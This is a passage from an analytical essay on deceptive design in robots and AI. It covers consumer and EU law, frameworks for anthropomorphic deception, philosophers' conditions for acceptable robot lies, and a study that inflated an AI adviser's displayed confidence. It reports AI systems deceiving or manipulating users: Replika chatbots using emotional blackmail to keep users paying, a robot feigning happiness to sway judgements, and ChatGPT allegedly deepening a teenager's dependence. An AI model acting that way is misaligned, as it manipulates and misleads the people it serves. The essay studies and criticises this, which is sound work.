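A company also loses little by disclosing a deception if hardly anyone notices the disclosure. The discount clubs displayed the wording the government required, but they put it below the button or next to something more eye-catching. A company could pass the test this way while deceiving almost as many people as before. People therefore have to understand the disclosure, and the company should check that they do.

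Despite these problems, disclosure is probably the most practical test, because a company can try it. TurboTax could tell a thousand customers that its animation is staged, then record how many mind, how many reread their returns and how many still pay. The results would be better evidence than a designer's opinion of what customers would accept.

### What the law forbids

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices or behavior regarding a product. The rippled progress bar probably would not be material. TurboTax's staged checks might be, if they persuaded people to pay.

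Good intentions are not a defence, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It also doesn't have to weigh the good that a material deception might do. Mathur and colleagues also describe the FTC's separate test for unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Benefits therefore count under this test, but a company needs to show actual benefits rather than good motives.

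In January 2024 the FTC ordered Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, to stop advertising products as free unless they were free for everyone or the advertisement clearly disclosed what share of taxpayers qualified. The agency had found that about two-thirds of taxpayers did not qualify for TurboTax's free version. It rejected Intuit's argument that many people could file for free, because the TurboTax advertisements could still mislead everyone else. Intuit challenged the order in a federal appeals court.

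The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard for them to cancel. Staff had named the cancellation process after the *Iliad*, Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion (a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds) without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easier way to cancel. Some of the people it enrolled may have saved more on delivery than they paid for Prime, but that would not mean they had agreed to join.

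Part of that case rested on a 2010 law that Congress passed after investigating discount clubs like the ones Nodder describes. Lawmakers didn't need a general theory of dark patterns to ban that practice; they required sellers to state the terms clearly and get the customer's informed consent before charging her.

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act's preamble describes dark patterns as doing this "either on purpose or in effect", so good intentions are no defence here either. In *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act*, Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues (2026) matched 59 known dark patterns to the kinds of violation in Article 25 and proposed eight design factors for judging when a pattern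 violates someone's autonomy.

Brenncke (2023) argues in *Regulating Dark Patterns* that EU rules on dark patterns use autonomy as their standard. If so, a platform could break those rules by deceiving users in a way that left them better off. However, Article 25 applies only to online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, not to a care robot or a tax program. It also leaves out practices that older consumer and privacy laws already cover. The main consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, has a condition much like the FTC's: a practice must be likely to cause the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that she would not otherwise have made.

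Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to making room for benevolent deception. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

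A company that meant well can still fall under the article, despite the word "purposefully". The article covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and the Act's preamble states that the company need not intend the harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also define deceptive techniques by their objective or their effect.

The AI Act therefore makes no exception for good motives, but a good result can be a defence because there is no breach without significant harm. The guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may feel discomfort and stress, but the Commission does not count this as significant harm because it is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The preamble also exempts lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards,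 for example by getting the patient's explicit consent. An AI version of the therapy robot could probably meet these conditions.

A chatbot that the AI Act does not ban could still break consumer law. EU rules may also become stricter. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It finished a public consultation in October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act will not affect companies soon.

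### Humanlike design and "banal" deception

Most of these laws were written with shops and websites in mind. Some researchers now argue that a machine's humanlike manner can itself be a dark pattern. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, reason that this manner exploits people's tendency to see human qualities in objects. They distinguish four levels of this deception according to what a system claims about itself.

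| Level | What the system claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No human qualities | A delivery robot that doesn't speak |
| 1 | A humanlike manner, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that calls itself "just a robot" |
| 2 | Goals of its own, without correcting the user's impression | An exercise coach that tells people "I believe in you!" |
| 3 | Feelings, beliefs or a lasting self | A companion chatbot that claims to miss its user |

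A single sentence can change a machine's level. A plain robot vacuum cleaner is at Level 0, but if it announced "I love to vacuum!" it would move to Level 3. If it then added that it was joking and couldn't love anything, it would drop to Level 1.

Feigned feelings can give a system more influence. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot tried to change people's estimates of how many jelly beans were in a jar. The robot was significantly more persuasive when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system. Its happiness was not evidence of the number of beans, so the people it persuaded let a feigned feeling affect a factual judgement.

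They recommend Level 1 for most uses. They might accept Level 2 for coaching or teaching, and Level 3 only in rare cases, such as telling a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die" while human help is on its way. Every level would require the user's explicit consent, given in a conversation about the system's aims, methods and risks. Nobody can calmly work through such a conversation in an emergency, so the person would have to agree beforehand. A system could also truthfully tell the person that help is coming and keep talking with them, without claiming to have feelings.

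Babel and colleagues seem to apply the word "deception" too widely. They define it as a deliberate act, but they also count humanlike design that misleads people unintentionally. They even treat a chatbot's "I think" as hiding the truth. Many adults probably read this phrase as a conventional way to express uncertainty, just as they don't wonder who "me" is when a button says "Remind me later". A child might take "I think" literally, and a designer who learns that children do this and keeps the wording for that reason has begun to deceive them.

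The companion chatbot Replika is a more serious example, and the motives behind it are mixed. Babel and colleagues place it at Level 3 because it tells users that it loves and misses them. They consider it debatable whether relieving loneliness justifies the risk of attachment and addiction. They also cite research that recorded Replika chatbots using emotional blackmail to keep people talking and get them to pay for upgrades. The conversation and the emotional pressure should be judged separately. An evening conversation may comfort a lonely person, but pleading with her to stay mainly serves the company, which could remove the pleading and keep the conversation.

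Babel and colleagues suggest that Level 3 systems may already fall under the AI Act's ban. That is far from certain, because the ban would cover a false "I missed you" only if it also distorted someone's decisions and caused significant harm. The Act separately requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but a user can know this and still believe the system cares about her.

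Other researchers emphasise the user's part in the illusion. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) apply the media scholar Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception", meaning deception that is part of how a technology ordinarily works. When a chatbot shows typing dots or uses sympathetic phrases, people complete the illusion from their experience of talking to other people. They may also keep up the pretence because it makes the conversation flow.

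This account fits chatbots better than the usual lists of dark patterns do, because a chatbot may have no hidden box or misleading button. But it could easily shift blame onto users. Narwane and colleagues recognise that calling users complicit may seem harsh, and argue that people who help produce an illusion can also learn to stop. That advice is reasonable for an adult who uses a chatbot to plan meals, but much weaker for someone who is lonely, ill or very young. The company also still chooses the cues and can measure how people respond to them.

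Their main example is a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his main companion, reinforced his emotional dependence on it and gave him information about methods of suicide. Only part of this complaint concerns an illusion, because giving a suicidal teenager such information would be a grave failure even if he had never mistaken the chatbot for a friend.

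Humanlike cues make these systems usable, which is the obvious reply to both papers. Anyone who can type and hold a conversation can use a chatbot without training, and speech recognition can work better when people talk to it naturally. Narwane and colleagues accept this and see it as the central difficulty, because the same cues help people and deceive them.

The difficulty is smaller if designers consider cues one at a time. "I found three flights" is just as useful to someone who knows there is no "I" behind it, and typing dots can truthfully show that an answer is coming. "I'll be sad if you go" doesn't help with the user's task, and it works best on someone who at least half believes it. Designers could keep the first two cues and drop the third without making the system harder to use.

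Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot won't remove every false impression. Babel and colleagues cite Marchegiani's argument that people can keep applying human social rules to a chatbot even when they know what it is. For example, a user might feel rude closing the window even though no single message has misled her. Narwane and colleagues therefore propose that auditors follow conversations over long periods instead of examining screenshots, since a friendly message that looks harmless on its own may have a different effect when someone receives it every night for a year.

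## Conditions proposed for acceptable deception

Consumer law forbids some harmful deceptions, but it doesn't specify which white lies a designer may program into a care robot. In *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin wrote that there were "absolutely no guidelines for researchers in this space", and left open whether deception by robots is justifiable at all. Philosophers and engineers have nevertheless proposed conditions for acceptable deception, but they disagree about whether the motive, the effects or the relationship between the robot and its user matters most.

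### Good motives and suitable contexts

The most permissive proposal comes from "White Lies and Silver Tongues" (2017), a chapter by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell. According to Danaher, they consider deception acceptable if the ulterior motive behind it is good enough to outweigh the norm of honesty.

On this account, a robot's motive for saying something matters more than whether it is true. For example, Isaac and Bridewell count pandering (flattering a particular audience without caring whether the flattery is true) as deception. A robot shop assistant that tells every customer a coat suits her is pandering, even when the coat does suit her. If a hospital robot gave similar compliments to cheer up patients after surgery, its better motive might make the compliments acceptable.

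There is some evidence that people judge robots this way. Danaher cites experiments by Malle, Voiklis and colleagues in which people expected robots, more than humans, to aim for the best overall result. But these experiments used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and Danaher doubts that the answers apply to companion robots. He adds that people's expectations don't determine what is right.

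A company can also easily claim a good motive, as Intuit could by describing TurboTax's staged checks as reassurance. Isaac and Bridewell's "greater good" doesn't have to benefit the listener, and it includes helping robots fit smoothly into social life. Suppose a hospital robot tells a patient that an emergency has delayed her scan, when the staff are at lunch. The lie keeps the ward calm, but she loses the chance to complain or go for lunch herself.

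Shim and Arkin avoid this problem by allowing a robot to deceive a person only for that person's benefit and in a suitable context. They look for such contexts in established human practices that a robot could follow. Doctors give placebos, rescuers avoid telling victims how badly hurt they are, and teachers can improve pupils' work by raising expectations of them.

However, an established practice can be wrong. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) mention the lies people used to tell the sick and dying, which are now uncommon. If Shim and Arkin had drawn up their list in the 1950s, it would probably have included hiding a fatal diagnosis.

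Shim and Arkin's rule also seems too narrow when a robot lies to protect its user. If a violent man comes to the door and asks a household robot whether his former wife is at home, the rule forbids a false "no" because the lie doesn't benefit him. Isaac and Bridewell would presumably allow it, and Danaher expects companion robots to sometimes mislead outsiders on their users' behalf. It would make sense to apply the rule only to lies told to the robot's own user and to judge lies to other people separately.

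### Approval from outside

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, covers deception in *Ethically Aligned Design*, its ethical guidance on autonomous and intelligent systems. The recommendations on affective systems, which detect, express or respond to emotions, generally allow deception when it benefits the person deceived and not the system itself. They give search and rescue and the care of children or elderly people as examples. Shim and Arkin's similar rule probably influenced the guidance, which lists three of their papers as further reading.

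The IEEE adds that a designer must justify any deception and that an external authority, such as a licensing body, should certify the justification. This is an improvement on leaving the decision to the company, but the authority would be certifying the designer's argument, not whether the deception worked. Shim and Arkin had a reasonable argument for a robot that reacted happily to wrong answers, yet they found no sign in their experiment that these reactions helped people remember. The IEEE also asks whether the lack of consent should restrict deception, but neither of its recommendations requires consent.

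In *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), Matthias proposes four criteria for permissible deception. He derives them from how deceptive robots affect users' trust and autonomy and how they erode trust in communication. His argument starts with users who know little about robots and so have a mistaken mental model of them. For example, an elderly patient may assume that a robot that can chat would also notice if she had a stroke. Even if the manufacturer never claimed this, a critic might accuse it of deceiving her.

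He argues that deception that meets the criteria is permissible and sometimes "morally indicated", meaning that the robot ought to deceive. This claim is stronger than Shim and Arkin's, and riskier in care work, because a carer who thinks she has a duty to lie to Maria about her dead husband may stop looking for honest ways to comfort her, such as asking how the couple met.

### Comfort that depends on an illusion

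The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects even to deceptions that make people feel better. In *The march of the robot dogs* (2002), he argues that people can benefit significantly from owning a robot pet only if they systematically delude themselves about their relationship with it. He considers this deplorable sentimentality that violates a weak duty people have to themselves to see the world accurately. He concludes that making such pets is unethical to the extent that their design assumes or encourages the delusion.

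A later paper by Sparrow and Sparrow goes further. According to Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, it treats every companion robot as deceptive because robots can never be genuine social actors. Prescott points out that, on this view, the UK research council's robotics principle against deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users could rule out all companion robots.

Raffaele Rodogno disagrees that sentimentality is involved. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, he draws on philosophers' work on why people have feelings about fiction. A reader can cry when a character dies without believing that anyone has died. Similarly, the owner of a robot dog might be fond of it without believing that it loves her, in which case her comfort doesn't depend on a delusion.

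This reply works for people who know what the robot is. Sharkey and Sharkey describe care homes that give baby dolls to people with dementia, many of whom come to believe the dolls are real. They try to feed the dolls, and some are willing to give up their beds so the dolls can sleep well. These people are unlike the reader of a novel, and it would be harsh to say they are neglecting a duty to see the world accurately when their illness prevents it. Sparrow's argument therefore applies best to healthy owners, and much less well to the patients whom carers most want to comfort.

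People still object to robot pets on similar grounds. In UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), the writer imagines developing dementia and would like their daughters to be reassured by seeing a happy parent. But the writer cares more that they feel deeply, because the pain and duty of loving someone with dementia change the people who do it. This seems a poor reason to withhold a robot dog from a distressed patient, since she would go without comfort for the sake of her relatives' character.

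The essay is more persuasive in its practical worry that companies will sell robot dogs well beyond care homes to make them profitable. It quotes an online comment from someone who wants one despite having no medical disability. If companies do this, limiting deception to a suitable context, as Shim and Arkin propose, won't achieve much unless someone also controls where the robots are sold.

### Harm, whatever the designer intended

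Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, and don't think it has to be intentional. A viceroy butterfly deceives birds without intending to, because it looks like the inedible monarch. Similarly, they say, a doll deceives someone who takes it for a baby, even though its makers designed it for children. They use the word more broadly than usual, but this puts the emphasis on what happens to the patient.

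They argue against Sorell and Draper (2017), who think that deception requires intent and is wrong in robotics only when the deceiver manipulates someone for selfish ends. Sorell and Draper see no deception in Paro, a furry robot seal used in therapy, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. On Sorell and Draper's view, a well-meaning company would do nothing wrong even if its robot misled people in a harmful way.

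Sharkey and Sharkey worry about two kinds of harm. One arises when people believe a robot cares about them. A child might tell it secrets that the manufacturer could use to sell her things, and an old man's family might visit less often because he seems to have company. The other arises when people overestimate what a robot understands. For example, a robot looking after a child would have to tell the difference between her picking up scissors for a craft project and poking them into a toaster.

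One proposal would require manufacturers to show that a robot causes no psychological harm and does not infringe human rights, much as drug companies must provide evidence about their products. Sensitive uses, such as caring for babies, young children or vulnerable older people, could be prohibited unless there was convincing evidence that they improved wellbeing. A quality mark could identify robots that had passed ethical checks. Manufacturers and programmers would also bear some responsibility for harm they should have foreseen, even if they never meant to deceive anyone.

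The burden of proof matters a lot here because neither side has much evidence. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that the harms to children are speculative, because it would be unethical to leave a child with only robots for company to find out. But the same restriction would prevent a manufacturer from proving that its robot nanny was safe, so the ban might never end. That seems acceptable for babies, who need human carers anyway. It is harder to justify for lonely adults, though researchers have already tested Paro in a randomised trial, so the standard isn't impossible to meet.

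### Concealment as betrayal

Danaher thinks a robot's lies about the outside world should be judged by the same rules as a person's. He is more lenient about feigned feelings, because of a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so we judge them by behaviour, and Danaher argues that we should judge robots in the same way. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but it would be better evidence if the robot followed someone around the room with its gaze and described her clothes. If a robot acts as if it cares about its user, and its behaviour is complete and consistent, she is entitled to treat the care as genuine.

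Danaher is stricter about robots that hide what they can do. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a sale, and thick ones, such as friendship. A contract can set out most of what a buyer and seller owe each other. Friends share a history and a sense of belonging, and they owe each other loyalty. Danaher argues that a robot can enter a thick relation with someone if it shares enough of that person's life. If it then uses a hidden camera against that person's interests, it betrays them, and an appeal to the greater good can't easily excuse the betrayal. A robot barista would probably stay in a thin relation with its customers.

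The manufacturer can't escape this duty by claiming that the robot is loyal to the company, because the shared history is with the user. Danaher recommends asking whose motives the robot serves, and compares the problem to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*. Cyrano writes love letters to Roxane for a handsome friend, and she falls in love with a man who doesn't really exist. A companion robot could likewise win someone's affection on behalf of an advertiser.

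Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, doubts that feigning and hiding are separate. A robot that pretends to have feelings also conceals that it has none. One that holds its chin as if pondering a question hides that it could answer immediately. Sætra therefore thinks that both kinds can be betrayal. Danaher could reply that betrayal depends on whether the concealment damages the relationship, but then the test is loyalty to the user rather than which state the robot hides.

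Ethical behaviourism has another weakness. Years of consistent kindness are good evidence that a friend cares, because it is hard for a person to fake affection for that long. A robot can fake affection as easily after years as on its first day, so its consistency may show only that the company that made it did thorough work.

Many people also seem to disagree with Danaher about feigned states. According to a summary by the science publisher Frontiers, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), the survey of three robot stories found that people accepted a lie about the world that spared someone pain, but not a robot's lies about its own capabilities. Danaher is arguing about what people should think, so this doesn't refute him, but a company that relied on his theory could still upset its customers.

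### Trust across society

Sætra is most concerned about people other than the one deceived. He argues that cooperation depends on a culture in which people expect the truth, and that deceptive robots could damage that culture in two ways. One is that people learn from experience. In the strategy called tit for tat, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so she answers a betrayal by not cooperating in the next round. Similarly, someone deceived by a robot may be slower to trust again, and Sætra thinks this distrust could extend to people as well as robots.

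The other process is slower. If robots deceive people by exploiting their social responses, those who respond least to social cues have an advantage. Sætra suggests that over a long time this could favour less trusting people and change the culture, even if nobody noticed the deceptions.

He thinks that even white lies have a downside. If your partner always says that your outfit looks good, you may still trust them in general, but you can no longer find out from them whether it does. Similarly, if a therapy robot praised every exercise, the patient could not tell from its praise how she was doing.

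Costs to other people can outweigh a real benefit to the user. Suppose that a robot's lie is worth 5 to her, and that 1,000 people hear about it and become slightly less willing to believe honest robots, at a cost of 0.01 each. The total cost is 10, twice the benefit. A rule that considered only the person deceived would still allow the lie. (The figures are invented.)

Sætra recognises that his argument needs evidence. He calls for research on whether distrust of robots spreads to people, and cites games in which lies meant to help others increased trust. Longoni and colleagues' experiments on failing algorithms don't show that people came to trust each other less, so they don't settle the question.

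Sætra proposes regulation, ethical conduct by producers and public education, because he thinks the industry has too many incentives to deceive. But education could reduce trust, as the warning did in the self-driving car experiment. Sætra might accept lower trust in robots if it protected trust between people, but honest manufacturers would also lose some of their users' trust.

### The proposals side by side

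The table compares seven of these positions. A dash means that the argument described above sets no condition on that point.

| | Isaac and Bridewell | Shim and Arkin | IEEE | Sparrow | Sharkey and Sharkey | Danaher | Sætra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Requires a greater good, not always the user's | Requires a benefit to the person deceived | Requires a benefit to the person deceived | Rejects comfort that needs a delusion | Requires it for sensitive uses | Requires loyalty to the user in thick relations | Accepts that it exists, but weighs it against social costs |
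| Evidence of benefit | – | Wants the motive validated in each context | Requires a justification, not a trial | – | Requires it for sensitive uses | – | Wants research on trust |
| Consent | – | – | Raises the question only | – | – | Lets agreements set most duties in thin relations | – |
| Discoverability | – | – | – | – | Doubts that constant reminders work, but wants data sharing disclosed | Wants special transparency in thick relations | Wants robots to signal their real capabilities |
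| Effect on autonomy | – | – | – | – | Covers it only through human rights | – | Counts manipulation as a reason against deceiving |
| Effect on trust | Lets a greater good override honesty | – | – | – | Warns of misplaced trust | Rejects betrayal | Rejects deception that erodes trust |
| Who decides | – | The robot's software, in contexts people have approved | The designer, with outside certification | – | The manufacturer must prove its case | Not the manufacturer alone | Regulators, not industry alone |

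None of these writers defends deceiving users simply to make money. Most also agree that some deceptions are harmless or useful. Even Sharkey and Sharkey, who would ban many care robots by default, do not object to a robot show that entertains an audience.

Better evidence would settle some of their disagreements. If trials proved that a robot pet made lonely people happier and did them no harm, Sharkey and Sharkey could accept it for the same uses that Shim and Arkin accept. Sparrow would still object if the happiness depended on a delusion. Danaher would deny that the robot deceived anyone, provided it behaved consistently and hid nothing. No trial could settle this dispute, because Sparrow and Danaher disagree about what makes a relationship genuine.

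These proposals include surprisingly little about consent or autonomy, although Matthias considers autonomy when deriving his criteria. A person who benefits from a deception and suffers no harm can still have good reason to object that nobody asked for her consent.

Newer proposals address some of these gaps. Babel and colleagues (2026) would require explicit consent to humanlike design. Narwane and colleagues (2026) propose long-term audits, which could reveal a loss of trust or growing dependence. Peng and Liu (2025) support deception by self-driving cars only under certain conditions, and they also treat a collapse of trust as a serious ethical problem.

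Researchers differ on whether deception should be easy to detect. *RoboLeaks* (2025) proposes robots that show signs of lying so that people can notice. But Esposito and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *RoboLeaks*, suggest in their review that research on how people detect deception could help designers make it subtler. They also imagine robots that adapt to each user's ability to detect and tolerate deception. Without strict limits, such a robot could deceive people with dementia the most, because they are among the least likely to notice.

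### Testing the rehabilitation robot

Brewer and colleagues' rehabilitation robot, which shows a patient less force than she exerts, meets some of these conditions better than others. It easily meets the condition on motive, since it is meant to help her recover the use of her hand. Shim and Arkin cite it as a successful use of deception, and Isaac and Bridewell would have little reason to object.

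The evidence of benefit is much weaker because the trial with three patients couldn't separate the effect of the distortion from that of honest encouragement. An authority following the IEEE's guidance might still certify the robot because the reasoning is plausible. Sharkey and Sharkey would probably keep it away from vulnerable older patients until someone ran a better trial.

That trial would need to compare distorted feedback with honest feedback. Suppose the difference in recovery is half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, each group would need about

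$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 63$$

patients, or 126 in total. (The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.) This is a lot more than three, but a few hospitals could manage it together.

Consent is easier to get because the distortion can still work after a warning, so a therapist could ask each patient for it before the first session. That would also answer most of Sparrow's objection, because the patient wouldn't need to delude herself to benefit. There is no good reason to skip consent when a robot's deception works without secrecy.

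The patient is unlikely to discover the distortion herself, because the software increases it too gradually. If she has agreed to it, the therapist could show her the true figures at the end of the programme, or earlier if she asks.

Agreement would also remove most of the threat to her autonomy, especially if she herself chose the goal of recovering the use of her hand. But she might still press too hard without noticing, so the robot would still need to enforce a limit based on the real force.

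Danaher would apply the same rules here as to a human therapist, because the false information is about the force the patient exerts rather than about the robot. He also notes that some professionals, such as lawyers, owe their clients legal duties of loyalty, and suggests that robots or their makers could take on similar duties. A clinic with such a duty could not use the distortion to make its results look better, for example by pushing patients harder just before an assessment.

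Sætra's concern about trust would remain. A patient who learns that one medical screen misled her might start to doubt her blood pressure monitor, which she needs to trust. The clinic could reduce this risk by using the distortion only in a clearly labelled training mode and keeping every other display accurate.

The remaining decision is who may turn that mode on. The manufacturer wants to sell the robot and the therapist wants good results, so an outside body should check the evidence and the safety limit. But only the patient can say whether she minds being misled, and she should be able to switch the distortion off at any time.

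## AI advice shown with more confidence than it has

An AI adviser can show a false figure for its own confidence, just as a rehabilitation robot can show a patient a false figure for the force she exerts. Designers usually try to calibrate the confidence figure to match how often the advice is right. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people would make better decisions if they saw a higher figure. On average they did, but the paper calls the work "an initial exploration", and honest information might have produced some or all of the gain.

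### Answering, seeing advice and answering again

Each participant answered 32 two-choice questions. Depending on the task, they chose the period of a painting, named the American city in a photograph, judged whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or guessed someone's income level from census data. The tasks came from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study with more than 1,100 online workers.

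Participants answered by moving a pointer along a slider. Each end stood for one answer, and the middle meant they had no idea. A marker then appeared on the slider to show the advice and its confidence, and they could move their pointer again. Being confident raised their bonus when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong. They never found out which answers were right.

The researchers averaged the answers of earlier participants who had worked without advice, and used the result as a stand-in for an AI's advice. Across the four tasks, the confidence of this advice differed from its accuracy by 7.4 percentage points on average, which the researchers considered roughly calibrated.

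In the first round, 246 people changed their answers about half the time after seeing the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore modelled this behaviour in two stages. A small neural network predicted whether a person would move her pointer, and a second one predicted how far if she did. Both used 12 pieces of information, including her first answer, the advice, her age and her education. On new participants, the second network explained 73% of the variation in how far they moved the pointer.

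The first network predicted that people were most likely to respond to advice that was confident and wrong. This makes sense because most people's first answers were right, so confident wrong advice usually contradicted them. Raising the displayed confidence therefore makes both good and bad advice more persuasive.

### How the function raises confidence

The researchers then looked for a way to alter the displayed confidence that would improve people's final answers. Their function starts with the odds that the advice is right. If the real confidence is *c*, the odds are *c*/(1 − *c*), and the displayed confidence is

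$$g(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha A + \beta)}} \qquad \text{where } A = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *c* is the confidence in the recommended answer, so it is at least 50%. The number α controls how quickly the displayed figure rises with the real one, and β raises the lowest figure people can see. With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed figure equals the real one.

Suppose α and β are both 1 and the real confidence is 60%. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and their natural logarithm is about 0.405. Adding 1 gives 1.405, which the formula converts to a displayed confidence of about 80%. Advice that is wrong 40% of the time now appears to be wrong only 20% of the time. A real confidence of 90% becomes 96%, and one just above 50% becomes 73%. The formula never changes which answer the advice recommends.

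To choose α and β, Vodrahalli and colleagues ran the altered advice through their model of human behaviour and adjusted both until the predicted final answers were as good as possible. The best version had a large β, which considerably raised the confidence shown for even very uncertain advice. They took this to mean that people don't find advice useful unless its confidence reaches a certain level.

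They also used a simpler model to show why overconfidence could help. For example, a person might follow advice only when its confidence is more than 10 points above her own. If she is 65% sure and the advice is shown with its real confidence of 70%, she keeps her own answer, although the advice is more likely to be right. Showing 76% instead would persuade her to switch.

This benefit is limited because, in the model, the person also adopts the displayed confidence as her own. Someone with no idea of the answer would need to see a confidence of just over 60% before she followed the advice. If the AI's real confidence is 55%, the penalty for her excess confidence cancels out the gain from the better answer. In the same model, it is sometimes better to show less confidence than the advice deserves, for example so that an underconfident person keeps an answer that is better than she thinks.

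### Better answers, especially about art

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly showed about half of them the AI's original confidence and the rest the altered confidence. On nearly all the tasks, people's accuracy and their confidence in the right answer improved more with the altered figures. The gains were larger for art and cities, where the advice was right 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and census data, where it was right 78% of the time.

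The researchers tried the same function on new participants in the United Kingdom, again with 50 people per task. With the altered confidence, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for art and 1.7 points higher for cities. The difference for cities is small enough to be due to chance. When they combined the American and British results, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

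The British figures compare people's final answers, so some of the difference could reflect how accurate each group was at the start. In another of the paper's experiments, starting accuracy for art ranged from 63% to 70% across groups of about 25 people.

A short calculation shows why better advice should produce larger gains. When a person and her adviser disagree on a question with two answers, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that the advice is right with probability *a* and she is right with probability *h*, and that their mistakes are independent. The probability that the advice is right when they disagree is then

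$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)}$$

In the first round, people without advice were right about 64% of the time on art and 73% on sarcasm. Using the accuracy of the advice in the main experiment, the formula estimates that when people and the advice disagreed, the advice was right 84% of the time on art and 57% on sarcasm. If people followed the advice in 100 more disagreements about art, they would gain 84 right answers and lose 16, for a net gain of 68. For sarcasm, the net gain would be only 14. Errors in the advice probably weren't independent of people's own errors, because the advice was an average of other people's answers and people tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Still, the benefit of persuading people to follow advice depends on how much better it is than their own judgement.

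### Were people correcting an understatement?

In the first round, Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, which was true partly because they had added a little random noise to it. They removed the noise for the main experiment, in which the advice on art was right 90% of the time. They do not report what they told these participants, but they mention no other change to the procedure, so they may well have said 80% again.

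If so, the researchers understated the accuracy of the advice by about 10 points for art and 7 for cities, while the accuracy they stated for sarcasm and census data was nearly right. The gains from raising the displayed confidence were also larger for art and cities. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from correcting a false impression they had created. But the calculation about disagreements predicts the same pattern without any such mistake, so the pattern alone can't show which explanation is right.

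The calibration error of 0.074 raises a similar doubt, because it combines all four tasks. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reanalysed data from the same four tasks, using only the Americans who had been told the advice was 80% accurate. It found average calibration errors of 0.084 for art and 0.109 for census data. These figures don't show whether the confidence was too high or too low. But an average of many people's guesses is often too cautious, so the original advice on art was plausibly underconfident. If so, raising its confidence would at first have brought it closer to the advice's actual accuracy.

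An additional experiment on art gives the best reason to doubt that deception was necessary. Vodrahalli and colleagues randomly assigned 100 Americans to four versions of the advice. In two versions, the marker showed the same confidence for every question, so it indicated the recommended answer but not the level of confidence in it.

| Confidence shown | Participants | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
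|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Altered by the function | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Always 75% | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% |
| Always 97.5% | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% |

The groups were small and started at different levels, so the researchers also compared people who had given similar first answers. On that measure, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original confidence, 28.5 with the function, 26.5 with a constant 75% and 29.1 with a constant 97.5%. (These gains are larger than the ones in the table because each range of first answers counts equally, however rare it was.)

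The function therefore did no better than a constant high figure that contained no information about individual questions. People seem to have needed a reason to take the advice seriously, rather than a figure altered for each question. The advice on art was right about 90% of the time, so a constant display of 90% would have been accurate overall, and it lies between the two constant figures that worked. No group saw that display, and no group saw unaltered confidence along with a clear statement that the advice was 90% accurate. Without such a comparison, the experiment shows that people made too little use of good advice, but not that deception was necessary to change this.

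Even the people who saw the altered confidence got only 82.7% right. They would have got about 90% right by copying the advice every time, and they could have been told this truthfully in the instructions.

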